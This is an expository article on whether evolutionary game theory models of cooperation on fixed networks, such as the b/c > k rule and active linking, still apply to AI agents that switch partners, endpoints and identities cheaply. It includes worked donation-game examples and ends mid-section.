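# Cheap partner switching among AI agents and models of cooperation on fixed networks

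## What models of cooperation assume about partners, and what AI agents can change

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behavior spreads in a population whose members interact, receive payoffs and change what they do in response. Biologists first used it to study animals, and social scientists later applied it to people and institutions. One of its oldest problems is why an agent would give something up to help another when it could accept help and give nothing back. Many answers depend on who interacts with whom. If each agent deals with the same few neighbors for a long time, cooperators can end up next to one another and benefit from each other's help.

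AI agents, programs that use a learned model to carry out tasks and deal with other programs, can change their neighbors. An agent that buys translations can switch suppliers in the middle of a job. Whether the older results hold for such agents depends on which parts of the contact pattern those results assume.

### The donation game

The usual test case is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c so that its partner receives a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls this game the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent earns:

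| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because a player earns one unit more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators earn 2 units each and two defectors earn nothing.

In a large well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If a share x of agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 per game on average and a defector earns 3x. These payoffs are 1.7 and 2.7 when 90 percent cooperate, and −0.7 and 0.3 when 10 percent do. The gap is always c, because both types are equally likely to meet a cooperator but only cooperators give up c. If higher-earning strategies spread, defection spreads from any mixed starting point, and the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls toward zero.

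Cooperators can do better than defectors only with some assortment, that is, if they meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Suppose cooperators meet a cooperator with probability p and defectors meet one with probability q. With the payoffs in the table, cooperators do better when 3p − 1 > 3q, so p must exceed q by more than one third, or by more than c/b in general.

### How strategies change, and how a network can help

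Strategy revision is the step at which an agent changes how it plays. Most of the theory models it as copying. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes a version in which an agent picks a "teacher", with higher earners more likely to be picked, and adopts the teacher's strategy. Another common rule compares two agents' payoffs and makes copying more likely the larger the difference. *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009), a review of models in which strategies and surroundings change together, also lists a rule under which an agent always copies its most successful neighbor.

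Software agents can revise their strategies in other ways. A reinforcement learner repeats the actions that earned it high rewards and need not know what anyone else earned. An operator can also replace the model behind an agent overnight. This resembles copying if operators install whichever model has earned the most for comparable agents, but not if they upgrade on a schedule or for reasons unrelated to the game. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, lists a hostile version of replacement among its threats as "model swapping", in which an agent runs an altered model at runtime.

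A network can protect cooperators. One example is a ring on which every agent plays its two immediate neighbors and a long run of cooperators sits beside a long run of defectors. A cooperator well inside its run earns 4, the cooperator at the border earns 1, the defector facing it earns 3, and the defectors farther in earn 0. When an agent at the border updates its strategy, it copies one of its two neighbors and is more likely to copy the one that earns more. The border defector is therefore more likely to copy its cooperating neighbor, which earns 1, than its defecting neighbor, which earns 0. The border cooperator is also more likely to copy a cooperator, because its cooperating neighbor earns 4 and its defecting neighbor earns 3. As a result, the run of cooperators tends to grow.

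This is network reciprocity, in which cooperation survives because cooperators on a network end up next to other cooperators. Perc and Szolnoki trace the idea to 1992 work by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which cooperators on a square lattice formed clusters that shielded them from defectors. An agent's neighborhood is the set of agents it interacts with, and its degree, k, is the number of agents in that set. Under the copying rule just used, cooperation wins on regular networks if b/c is greater than k and payoffs influence copying only slightly.

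The protection depends on how agents revise their strategies. If the border cooperator compares its own payoff of 1 with the neighboring defector's 3, it will tend to defect, and cooperators lose ground even though the ring and the payoffs are the same. Nowak and colleagues note a similar reversal when a successful agent first reproduces and then displaces a random neighbor. Under that rule, a regular network helps cooperators no more than a well-mixed population does. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, concludes more generally that the effect of a network depends on the update rule. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) finds no network reciprocity at all when agents revise without comparing payoffs. Networks may therefore fail to protect cooperation among reinforcement learners, since an agent that learns only from its own rewards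 does not compare them with its neighbors' rewards.

The result also depends on the ring staying fixed. The border defector earns 3 because one of its two neighbors is a defector too. If it could replace that neighbor with a cooperator from elsewhere, it would earn 6, more than any cooperator on the ring. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) observed in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* that most classic models fixed the ties from the outset, so agents could change their behavior but not their partners. Nowak and colleagues, whose own results mostly concern fixed graphs, called this "an important limitation of the existing theory".

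### Counterparty, endpoint and identity

"Switching" can mean several things for a software agent, and these violate different assumptions of the models. One concrete case is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and later contributed to a project under the Linux Foundation (*Agent-Canary-Mas*, 2026). Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable file that lists its skills, provider and security requirements, and the interfaces through which others can call it. A client agent fetches the card, picks an interface it can use and sends a message.

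If the agent that buys translations stops using one translation agent and hires another, it changes its counterparty. Under A2A, it may need only to read another agent's card and send its next message there, although the new supplier may require credentials first. Changing counterparties breaks the assumption of stable neighbors, on which the clusters in the ring depend.

The translation agent may instead change its endpoint, by moving to a new address or taking orders through a different service. The same two agents can keep trading afterward, so the neighborhood may survive, but the map of who can reach whom changes. A model on a fixed graph usually treats that map and the list of actual partners as the same thing, though for software the two can differ. *Agent Communications toward Agentic AI at Edge* (2025) describes three ways to publish cards under A2A: at a standard web address open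 to anyone, in a central registry that clients query, or through an interface that serves only authenticated clients. The standard address helps only a client that already knows which domain to look up, and *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) objected that the specification left open how agents find one another's cards. An agent could therefore switch among a dozen suppliers at no cost and still have no way to find new ones.

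A translation agent with a record of bad work may also close its account and come back under a new name, in which case the assumption of a stable record fails. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of reputation in agent markets, argues that an identity is easier to abandon and recreate when no verified, lasting person or firm stands behind it, so reputational losses need not be permanent. Signed cards help only in part. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a signature can show where a card came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true.

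*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) proposes adding a permanent name to the agent card so that references to an agent keep working when its address changes. Anyone who counts partners by the names in a log will mistake a renamed agent for a new partner. They will also miss the change when an operator puts a different model behind an old name, and the record under that name will then describe the previous model's conduct.

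### Play, linking and revision rates

An agent's play rate is how often it interacts, its revision rate is how often it changes strategy, and its linking rate is how often it rewires, which means dropping one partner and linking to another. When a paper on cooperation reports that rewiring is faster than strategy change, it means that the linking rate is higher than the revision rate. This comparison omits the play rate, so it doesn't determine how many games two partners play before they part.

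Santos and colleagues use a ratio W, the time scale of strategy change divided by the time scale of link change, so a larger W means that links change faster relative to strategies. *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, by Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, also uses one time scale for links and one for strategies. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010), each step is a chance to change either a strategy or a link. None of these models has a separate time scale for play. An agent's payoff is what it would earn from its current links, or from the average pattern of links when they change fast. *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) combines play and revision in one "generation", which is a round of games with all neighbors followed by a chance to imitate.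 The network changes after a set number of generations.

The omission can change results. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez varied how many random pairs play between strategy revisions. The usual assumption, that everyone plays everyone before anyone revises, corresponds to a very large number of pairs. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate. With many games per revision, either strategy could take over, and the dividing line was at about 49 percent cooperators. With one game per revision, the dynamics always favored the safe, uncooperative strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, having few games per revision strengthened the defectors' advantage. These populations had no links to break, so the results concern only play and revision, but they are reason enough to take the play rate into account.

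Suppose a buying agent makes 100 purchases a day, changes supplier once a day and receives a new strategy every 30 days. Its linking rate is 30 times its revision rate, and it deals with each supplier 100 times. A second agent with the same workload changes supplier after every purchase, so its linking rate is 3,000 times its revision rate and it deals with each supplier once. Both count as fast linkers in a model that includes only these two rates. But the first agent has time to notice bad work and leave, and a supplier has some reason to keep its business. A supplier has no such reason with the second agent unless word of the supplier's conduct reaches later buyers.

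Experiments with people tend to have lower ratios of linking speed to revision speed. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) points out that when experimenters let a random fraction of pairs update their link in each round, that fraction is the ratio. The ratio in these experiments therefore cannot exceed one, which is below the range of either buying agent.

### Blind and selective switching

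Speed alone does not say whom an agent leaves. Blind switching ignores how partners behave; selective switching keeps cooperators and drops defectors.

Li and colleagues studied blind change, in which agents have no say in whom they meet. They replayed recorded contacts among conference visitors, school pupils and office workers as a changing network and had simulated agents play a prisoner's dilemma on it. Cooperation was generally higher than on a frozen version of the same network, except where the network changed about as fast as strategies did, which left clusters no time to settle. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) also notes that frequent switching can suppress cooperation in earlier models of changing networks. Blind change is therefore not always harmful, but when it is very fast it tends to move the population back toward the well-mixed case.

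In the model of Santos and colleagues, every agent, including defectors, is content with partners that cooperate and tries to replace those that defect. Wu and colleagues let this selectivity vary by giving each type of link its own chance of breaking. They find that when linking is fast, cooperation can hold only if links between a cooperator and a defector break more easily than links between two cooperators, and by a wide enough margin. If all links are equally likely to break, fast linking produces no assortment.

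An agent can be selective both in leaving partners and in choosing new ones, but the two require different information. It can leave a defector based only on its own experience. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) cites work in which changing partners did more for cooperation than answering defection with defection. To pick a good replacement among strangers, an agent needs a record of their past conduct, which strangers can erase if they can easily change identity. Perc and Szolnoki caution that a rule that cooperators link only with cooperators will naturally favor cooperation, so a model that assumes such a rule is weak evidence that real agents would behave that way.

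### Four views of how to model agents that switch

The first view is that models should keep the graph because enough links, or enough of the map of who can reach whom, last longer than the strategies played on them. The second is that models should use a well-mixed population playing a game with changed payoffs, because links that turn over many times between strategy revisions matter only through their averages, as in the "active linking" model of Pacheco and colleagues. The third is that models should use pairs that play until one partner leaves, since the prospect of losing a good partner may keep agents cooperating even without a fixed neighborhood. The fourth is that easy identity change is the main problem, because an agent that can drop a bad record and return as a stranger (whitewashing) escapes penalties that depend on others recognizing it.

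The choice between a fixed graph and a well-mixed population as a model depends on how fast agents change partners relative to how fast they change strategies. How selectively agents drop partners matters for both the well-mixed and the pair models, since fast switching helps cooperators only if defectors lose partners more often than cooperators do. It also matters whether identities persist long enough for an agent's past conduct to affect who will deal with it next.

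## The case for keeping graph models

A graph model represents which agents deal with one another. The well-mixed model is the special case of a complete graph, in which every agent is linked to every other. It is a poor description of an agent that does business with a dozen others in a population of a million.

Supporters of graph models can accept that AI agents switch partners easily. They argue that such agents may still deal with a small and fairly stable set of others, and that a graph whose links change can sometimes support cooperation better than a fixed one. The first argument rests on a result about the number of neighbors.

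### From clusters to a rule

*Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes Nowak and May's 1992 model, in which agents on a square lattice play only with their four or eight immediate neighbors. Each agent then copies the best earner nearby. Suppose agents with four neighbors play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbors and earns 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbor and earns 3, so it copies the cooperator and the block of cooperators grows.

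But the shape of the border matters. A defector that juts into the cooperators' block and touches three of them earns 9. No cooperator can earn more than 8, so the three neighbors start defecting. In general, according to EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations of evolutionary games, clusters of cooperators can expand along straight borders but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged edges.

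Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a condition that does not require following these shapes. They put a single cooperator at a random position among defectors on a fixed graph and calculated the probability that its strategy takes over the population. In a population of N agents, a strategy with no effect on payoffs takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favors cooperation if the probability is higher than 1/N for a lone cooperator among defectors and lower than 1/N for a lone defector among cooperators. On a graph where everyone has k neighbors, both conditions hold when b/c is greater than k.

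The derivation assumes that N is much larger than k and that selection is weak, meaning that the game has only a small effect on which strategies spread. It also assumes "death-birth" updating, the copying rule from the ring example, in which a random agent gives up its strategy and its neighbors compete to fill the vacancy. Each neighbor's chance of winning is proportional to its fitness, which is a fixed baseline plus a small contribution from its payoff. A rough software counterpart is an operator who retires an agent's model and installs one that a trading partner uses, with a slight preference for partners that earn more. If the operator always installs the top earner's model, selection is strong and the derivation does not apply. In the lattice example, agents always copied the best earner, so cooperators advanced along the straight border even though b/c = 3 is below the threshold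 for four neighbors.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule b/c > k with a million simulated runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500, on rings, lattices, random graphs and scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many links. The results fit the rule well, although the condition appeared to be necessary but not quite sufficient. They differed most from the rule on irregular graphs with an average of ten neighbors per agent.

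Later work replaced k with more refined measures. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) studied graphs whose links differ in strength but add up to the same total for every agent, and summarized the graph's influence with an "effective degree". *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* shows that the threshold can fall below the average number of neighbors if agents with many links revise their strategies less often than the rest.

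### Where the rule comes from

The calculation uses pair approximation, which tracks how often linked agents have the same strategy and ignores larger patterns. Because selection is weak, the mix of pairs settles close to the state it would reach if payoffs did not matter. Counting links between cooperators gives that state.

Let n_C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's k − 1 neighbors other than the one involved in the copying, and let n_D be the same average for a defector.

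1. Suppose a defector gives up its strategy and copies a cooperating neighbor. The new cooperator has a link to the cooperator it copied. Its other k − 1 neighbors are those that surrounded a defector a moment ago, so n_D of them cooperate on average. The change creates 1 + n_D links between cooperators.

2. Suppose instead that a cooperator copies a defecting neighbor. That neighbor defects, and n_C of the other k − 1 cooperate on average. The change destroys n_C links between cooperators.

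3. When payoffs barely matter, the two changes are equally common. The number of links between cooperators therefore holds steady only if n_C = n_D + 1.

A cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbors than a defector does, because copying makes neighbors alike.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacancy next to both of them, the cooperator's payoff is b × n_C − kc, where k is its number of neighbors, and the defector's is b × n_D. Both received the same amount from the agent that held the vacant position, so that amount cancels out. The cooperator's lead is b(n_C − n_D) − kc, which equals b − kc and is positive when b/c > k. Each additional neighbor lowers the cooperator's payoff by another c, but its advantage in cooperating neighbors stays at one.

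With k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, and half the population cooperating, a cooperator has on average two cooperators among its three other neighbors, and a defector has one. The cooperator earns 5 × 2 − 4 = 6 and the defector earns 5. A fifth neighbor would eliminate this lead of 1.

A small change in how agents revise their strategies would also eliminate cooperation's advantage. Ohtsuki and colleagues examined a version in which a revising agent may keep its current strategy, with a probability that depends on its own payoff. As on the ring, this helps defectors at the border, and the threshold rises to k + 2. With four neighbors, b/c must exceed 6, so the cooperators in the example would lose. An operator who replaces a model only after comparing its earnings with the alternatives is closer to this version than to death-birth updating.

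### What blind rewiring removes

Suppose every agent's four neighbors all change at random between one strategy revision and the next, and half the population still cooperates. A cooperator and a defector then each have, on average, 1.5 cooperators among their three other neighbors, so the cooperator earns 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 and the defector earns 7.5. The cooperator no longer has an extra cooperating neighbor to offset its cost of 4. A larger benefit would not help, because it would raise both payoffs equally.

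Fast rewiring that ignores partners' behavior ends cooperation that depends on clusters. Copying still gives two neighbors the same strategy, but they separate before either can benefit from sharing it.

*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports a similar contrast in simulations of learners that adjust to their own rewards. The study compared 100 players on a static network with players on a network whose links were shuffled. When each player had two neighbors, the static network produced more cooperation at b/c = 6 but not at b/c = 2. Both outcomes agree with earlier experiments on people. They also suggest that a fixed network can help sustain cooperation among agents that never compare payoffs, although the benefit appeared only with few neighbors and a high b/c.

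Most rewiring is less drastic than a complete redraw. Ohtsuki and colleagues keep the graph fixed, but adding random link changes to their equation for pairs gives a rough idea of how quickly the advantage shrinks. Let e be the number of extra cooperating neighbors, which is 1 on a fixed graph, and let r be the average number of times each link changes at random for every time an agent revises its strategy. The mix of pairs is then steady when

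(1 − e)(1 − e/(k − 1)) = rke / (2(k − 1)).

The left side represents copying, which builds up likeness between neighbors, and the right side represents random replacement, which breaks it down. A cooperator's lead is now be − kc, so cooperation needs b/c > k/e. With four neighbors this gives:

| Random changes per link, per strategy revision (r) | Extra cooperating neighbors (e) | b/c must exceed |
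|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 32 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 85 |

These figures depend on the assumptions of the original rule and are not precise predictions, but they show that the decline starts early. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators keep their lead only if the average link lasts longer than about 3.6 strategy revisions. The last row has the same ratio as the buying agent that changes supplier daily and receives a new strategy every 30 days. At that speed, a graph of four blindly chosen neighbors gives cooperators almost no protection.

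### Graphs that change but remain graphs

The calculation above assumes that each new partner is drawn from the whole population, but real partner changes may be much more limited. Suppose a buying agent has only twelve approved suppliers, uses four at a time and rotates among them at random. If it goes through the list many times between strategy revisions, its payoff is an average over all twelve, so k should be 12. Cooperation then fails at b/c = 5, but the rule still favors it at b/c = 20, as long as the lists stay fixed and form a large, sparse graph. If the agent instead drew its four suppliers from the entire market, no fixed value of b/c would be enough to favor cooperation as the market grew.

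*Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) gives a more general version of this reply. In its model, the population moves among a set of networks. At each step, the agents play the donation game with their current neighbors, one agent revises its strategy by copying a neighbor, and the network then stays the same or changes to another in the set. The transition probabilities do not depend on the agents' behavior, so agents cannot change the network to escape defectors.

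The model of changing networks uses the same test as Ohtsuki and colleagues, which is whether a cooperator's strategy takes over more often than it would by chance. Weak selection again makes the problem manageable, because one can first work out how copying alone would distribute strategies across the networks. This is done by tracing strategies backward to find how likely two agents are to have inherited theirs from the same source. One can then calculate how much help cooperators receive from one another, and from that the value of b/c at which selection begins to favor them.

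For a large class of networks, switching from one to another can favor cooperation even when each would inhibit it if it stayed in place. This is possible because each network starts with the arrangement of strategies left by the previous one, and a network that would suppress cooperation from a random start may not do so when cooperators are already grouped together. Su and colleagues also find that unevenness within a network tends to hinder cooperation, but unevenness over time tends to promote it.

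The result shows that change imposed from outside need not destroy cooperation, but not that any particular sequence of changes will help. The speed of change also matters. If the network changes so rarely that one strategy takes over first, the outcome is the same as on a static network. If it alternates very quickly among a few networks, agents face something close to the average of those networks. That average is still a sparse graph if each agent meets the same few others in every network, but it approaches the complete graph if the networks together connect every pair of agents. For an AI agent, the number of different partners it meets between strategy revisions may be more informative than the number of times it switches partners.

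### How slow the change has to be

In the simulations by Li and colleagues, changing networks usually had more cooperators than frozen ones. The changing network is a series of snapshots, and a parameter g sets how many rounds of play and imitation take place on each. Frozen networks did better only when g was small, so that the network changed after only a few rounds. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that changing ties favor selfish behavior, since that study allowed only one game per snapshot and comparatively few strategy updates.

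A large g means that strategies change many times while the links stay in place. Easy partner switching among AI agents would instead make links change many times for each change of strategy. An agent that changes partners daily and strategy monthly goes through about 30 sets of links per strategy change, whereas even g = 1 gives every agent a chance to revise its strategy within each set. The simulations therefore support using graph models for slowly changing networks but give little reason to use them for very fast ones.

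Part of the advantage probably comes from having fewer partners at a time. The static network used for comparison merges all the recorded contacts, so agents on it deal at once with everyone they ever met, while agents on the changing network deal only with their neighbors in the current snapshot. In Li and colleagues' simulations on artificial networks, the gap between changing and static versions narrowed as more of the links became active in each snapshot. *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner’s dilemma* connects this explicitly to the b/c > k rule. It places organisms on a lattice with four neighbors each and divides their interactions among time slots. Cooperation often took over with b/c at or below 4, which appears to violate the rule. But organisms in different slots do not meet, so each had fewer than four neighbors at a time. With an even spread over t slots,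 the effective number of neighbors would be k/t.

Li and colleagues conclude that change over time is enough to improve cooperation, since the effect survived when they randomized the contacts. The game in their main simulations is milder than the donation game because a cooperator that meets a defector earns zero, the same as two defectors earn, instead of losing c. The main finding held when they made that outcome worse for the cooperator and when they varied the rule for revising strategies.

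The amount of change between snapshots had a separate effect on cooperation. Li and colleagues measured it by taking all the links present in either of two successive snapshots and calculating the share that appear in only one. The measure is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every link is replaced. Cooperation was highest at intermediate values. It was lower when contacts came in short, intense bursts separated by long silences, because members of a cluster were then often active at different times. Randomizing the timing and partners of contacts removed the bursts and generally raised cooperation. Software agents that sit idle between jobs and then exchange hundreds of messages in a minute could have the same problem, even if their average rate of partner change looked favorable.

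The order of interactions can matter as well as speed. *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* (Meng, McAvoy and Li, 2025) derives a condition for cooperation under any schedule of contacts and finds that agents with many links should take part in the later interactions. *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* (Sheng, Li and Wang, 2023) identifies when a network that starts small and grows gives cooperators a better chance of taking over than the finished network would. Both results are most useful where someone controls the schedule, as the operator of an agent marketplace might. A well-mixed model cannot represent either result because it does not track who meets whom or in what order.

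### What would have to be true of AI agents

Graph models can describe a population of AI agents only if something limits whom the agents deal with and that limit lasts while the agents revise their strategies several times.

An approved-partner list would do this if the operator enforced it and kept it short relative to b/c. The agent could then switch partners within the list as often as it liked, but the list itself would generally have to change more slowly than agents' strategies. If an operator reviewed the list once a year and replaced the agent's model every month, strategies would change about twelve times per review, and a cluster of cooperators might have time to form. If the operator revised the list weekly and replaced the model yearly, a cluster would not have time to form unless the new entries came from the same small group as the old ones.

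Fixed pipelines would give even smaller neighborhoods. An agent that receives work from one agent and passes it to another has two neighbors, so cooperation would need b/c above 2 under death-birth updating and above 4 if agents also weigh their own payoff when revising. But the agents in a pipeline usually do different jobs. A translation agent cannot copy the way a payment agent processes invoices, although it could copy a general policy such as checking its work before passing it on. The graph result would apply only to behavior that both linked agents could adopt.

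If integrating with a new partner cost enough, agents could stay with their current partners without any rule against switching. In the donation game, replacing one defecting partner with a cooperating one is worth b per round. With b = 3 and 100 rounds left, an agent that knew of a cooperating replacement would keep a defecting partner only if connecting to the replacement cost more than 300. A lower cost would deter an agent that knew nothing about the alternatives, because a random replacement might be no better than its current partner.

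None of these limits would be enough unless strategies also spread along the same links. In the derivation of b/c > k, a cooperator's extra cooperating neighbor is the one whose strategy it copied. If agents instead copy from the whole population, for example because every operator consults the same public ranking of models, a new cooperator is no more likely than any other agent to be a neighbor of the one it copied. Cooperators and defectors then end up with equally many cooperating neighbors on average, and the advantage disappears even if no agent ever changes partners.

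## The case for a well-mixed population playing a changed game

The well-mixed view assumes that agents copy strategies from the whole population, a case in which graph models fail. It also assumes that links change so often between strategy revisions that no cluster lasts. Cooperation can still spread if links between two cooperators last longer than links between a cooperator and a defector.

The main model of this kind is active linking, which Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak introduced in *Active linking in evolutionary games* (2006). They dropped the usual assumption that agents meet at random and cannot control how often or how long they interact. Agents instead form and break links at different rates, and the analysis replaces the changing network with one table of average payoffs.

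### How links form and break

Each agent's propensity to form links, α, depends on its strategy. Two unlinked agents with strategies i and j form a link at rate α_i × α_j, and the link breaks at rate γ_ij. With two strategies there are three kinds of link: cooperator–cooperator (CC), cooperator–defector (CD) and defector–defector (DD).

Let N_ij be the number of possible links of one kind and X_ij the number that exist. Pacheco and colleagues write the rate of change of X_ij as

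α_i α_j (N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ij X_ij.

New links between unlinked pairs add to the total, and broken links subtract from it. The two balance when the share of possible links that are active is

φ_ij = α_i α_j / (α_i α_j + γ_ij).

This is also the share of time that any particular pair spends linked.

If links settle into this balance long before strategies change, an agent's payoff is an average over many sets of links. A cooperator earns b − c from another cooperator while the two are linked, so on average it earns (b − c)φ_CC from each cooperator in the population. In general, if strategy i earns M_ij against strategy j while they are linked, its average payoff is M_ij × φ_ij. Strategies then evolve as they would if every agent were permanently linked to every other and the game had these average payoffs. The 2007 review *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* calls the game with these payoffs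 "renormalised".

### A worked example

Pacheco and colleagues use a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Cooperators and defectors have the same propensity to form links, α = 0.4, so every kind of link forms at rate 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Only the breaking rates differ:

| Link | Formation rate | Breaking rate | Share active (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.615 |
| CD | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
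| DD | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.333 |

Multiplying each payoff by its φ gives the changed game:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.5 × 0.615 = 0.308 | −0.5 × 0.167 = −0.083 |
| Agent defects | 1 × 0.167 = 0.167 | 0 |

In the original game, defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In the changed game, a player does better by matching the partner's move. Against a cooperator, for example, cooperating yields 0.308 and defecting yields 0.167. The changed game is therefore a coordination game, in which each strategy does better than the other once it is common enough in the population.

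If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.308x − 0.083(1 − x) from an average member of the population and a defector earns 0.167x. These payoffs are equal at x = 0.37. Cooperation spreads above this dividing line, and defection spreads below it. Pacheco and colleagues give a figure of about 35 percent for their simulations.

The simulations use 100 agents. At each revision, one cooperator and one defector are drawn from the whole population, and one copies the other's strategy. The higher earner is more likely to be copied. If half the agents cooperate and everyone is always linked to everyone, a cooperator earns −0.5 and a defector earns 50. At the example's selection strength, the defector then copies the cooperator 0.6 percent of the time. With active linking, the cooperator earns 10.9 and the defector 8.3, and the defector copies the cooperator 56 percent of the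 time. That small advantage recurs at every revision and grows as cooperators become more common. Pacheco and colleagues find that cooperators starting at half the population almost always take over.

### The condition for cooperation

The general condition uses r, the proportion by which a CD pair's linked time falls short of a CC pair's:

r = (φ_CC − φ_CD) / φ_CC.

In the example, r = (0.615 − 0.167) / 0.615 = 0.73. The donation game becomes a coordination game when a cooperator earns more than a defector from dealing with cooperators, that is, when (b − c)φ_CC > bφ_CD. Rearranging gives r > c/b, which holds in the example because c/b is 0.5.

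This has the same form as Hamilton's rule. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that natural selection favors helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the genetic relatedness between helper and recipient. In active linking, r instead measures how much longer cooperators stay linked to one another than to defectors, and the agents need no common ancestry.

The likeness is only formal in another respect too. Meeting the condition means that cooperation can hold once it is common, and not that it can spread when it is rare. A lone cooperator among defectors has nobody to cooperate with and pays c on every link, so it earns less than the defectors do. The share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread is (1 − r)c / [r(b − c)], which gives:

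| r | Share needed if b/c = 2 | Share needed if b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Cooperation always loses | 58% |
| 0.60 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.73 | 37% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 3% |

More selective linking lowers the threshold but never removes it in a large population. A group of AI agents could start above the threshold if a few developers supplied most of the agents and made them cooperate by default. If defection were already the norm, fast and selective partner switching would not be enough to reverse that.

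Rare cooperators do better in the snowdrift game than in the donation game. The snowdrift game is a milder dilemma in which cooperators share the cost of a task that benefits both players. Active linking can make cooperation the better strategy in this game whatever others do, so one cooperator is enough for cooperation to start spreading. This requires r > c/(2b), half the assortment needed in the donation game.

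If all three values of φ are equal, r is zero. Every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so defecting still yields the higher payoff in every case, and the dilemma is unchanged however fast the links turn over. The graph models give the same result for blind rewiring.

φ_CC can exceed φ_CD even if agents leave defectors no sooner than they leave cooperators. Suppose every link breaks at rate 0.3, but cooperators look for partners more actively than defectors, with α = 0.8 against 0.2. Then φ_CC is 0.68, φ_CD is 0.35 and r is 0.49, so cooperation can hold if b/c is above about 2.05. Cooperators can also benefit when linking doesn't depend on strategy, if links change slowly enough for groups to persist. In *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2009), the same rules for adding and deleting links apply to both strategies. Defectors do better than cooperators within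 a group, but groups of cooperators spread much better than groups of defectors, and under some settings cooperators take over completely. In the fast-linking limit, such groups have no time to form.

### What "well-mixed" describes

In active linking, the term "well-mixed" describes the calculation, not the agents' contacts, which are far from random in the example. With 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, a cooperator has on average 30 cooperating partners and 8 defecting ones at any moment, while a defector has 8 cooperating partners and 16 defecting ones. About 78 percent of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with 34 percent of a defector's.

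On a fixed graph, this kind of assortment arises because agents copy their neighbors and then stay next to them. In active linking, it arises because some links last longer than others. An agent that switches to cooperation soon acquires the mix of partners typical of a cooperator, even if it copied an agent it had never dealt with. The active-linking model can therefore apply when operators all choose from the same public ranking of AI models, a case in which the fixed-graph result fails.

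Cooperators in the example earn more in total only because they have more partners, about 38 against 25, and so play more games. A defector earns 0.34 per game and a cooperator 0.28. If both strategies played equally many games, cooperators would earn more only if their share of cooperating partners exceeded the defectors' share by more than c/b, which is 50 percentage points here. The actual difference is 45 points.

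With these rates, the difference never exceeds about 46 points, whatever share of the population cooperates. If operators copied the agent with the highest earnings per job instead of the highest total, defection would win from any starting point. Total earnings are a reasonable measure for software that can take on more work by running more copies. They are less suitable for an agent with a fixed budget or a fixed number of jobs to place, because losing a partner does not reduce how much that agent trades.

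### Easy matching can weaken assortment

Switching partners means leaving one and finding another, and these two steps can have opposite effects. Doubling every formation rate and every breaking rate leaves φ unchanged. But if only link formation speeds up, cooperators and defectors who have separated are soon linked again.

If every link in the example forms ten times as fast, at rate 1.6, while the breaking rates stay the same, CC pairs are linked 94 percent of the time and CD pairs 67 percent, so r falls from 0.73 to 0.29. Cooperation can then no longer hold at b/c = 2, even though a cooperator still leaves defectors eight times as readily as it leaves other cooperators. A directory that connects agents instantly could have this effect if agents can take on unlimited partners and do not remember whom they have left.

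The breaking rates are inputs to the model, so they also need a justification. Pacheco and colleagues justify them by making a link's lifetime proportional to the average profit its two agents earn from it. A CD link then lasts half as long as a CC link, and a DD link breaks at once. Under this rule, r is 1/(2 + θ), where θ is the lifetime of a CC link multiplied by the rate at which links form. Cooperation then requires b/c > 2 + θ, so the worked example, with a b/c of 2, can never meet the condition. That example assumes agents are much more selective than this profit rule would make them.

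Wu and colleagues keep the total number of links constant, so links do not build up. Their model picks a link at random and breaks it with a probability that depends on its type. If the link breaks, one of the two agents it connected, picked at random, links to a random agent that is not already its neighbor. Agents can thus be selective about which links end, but they cannot choose their new partners.

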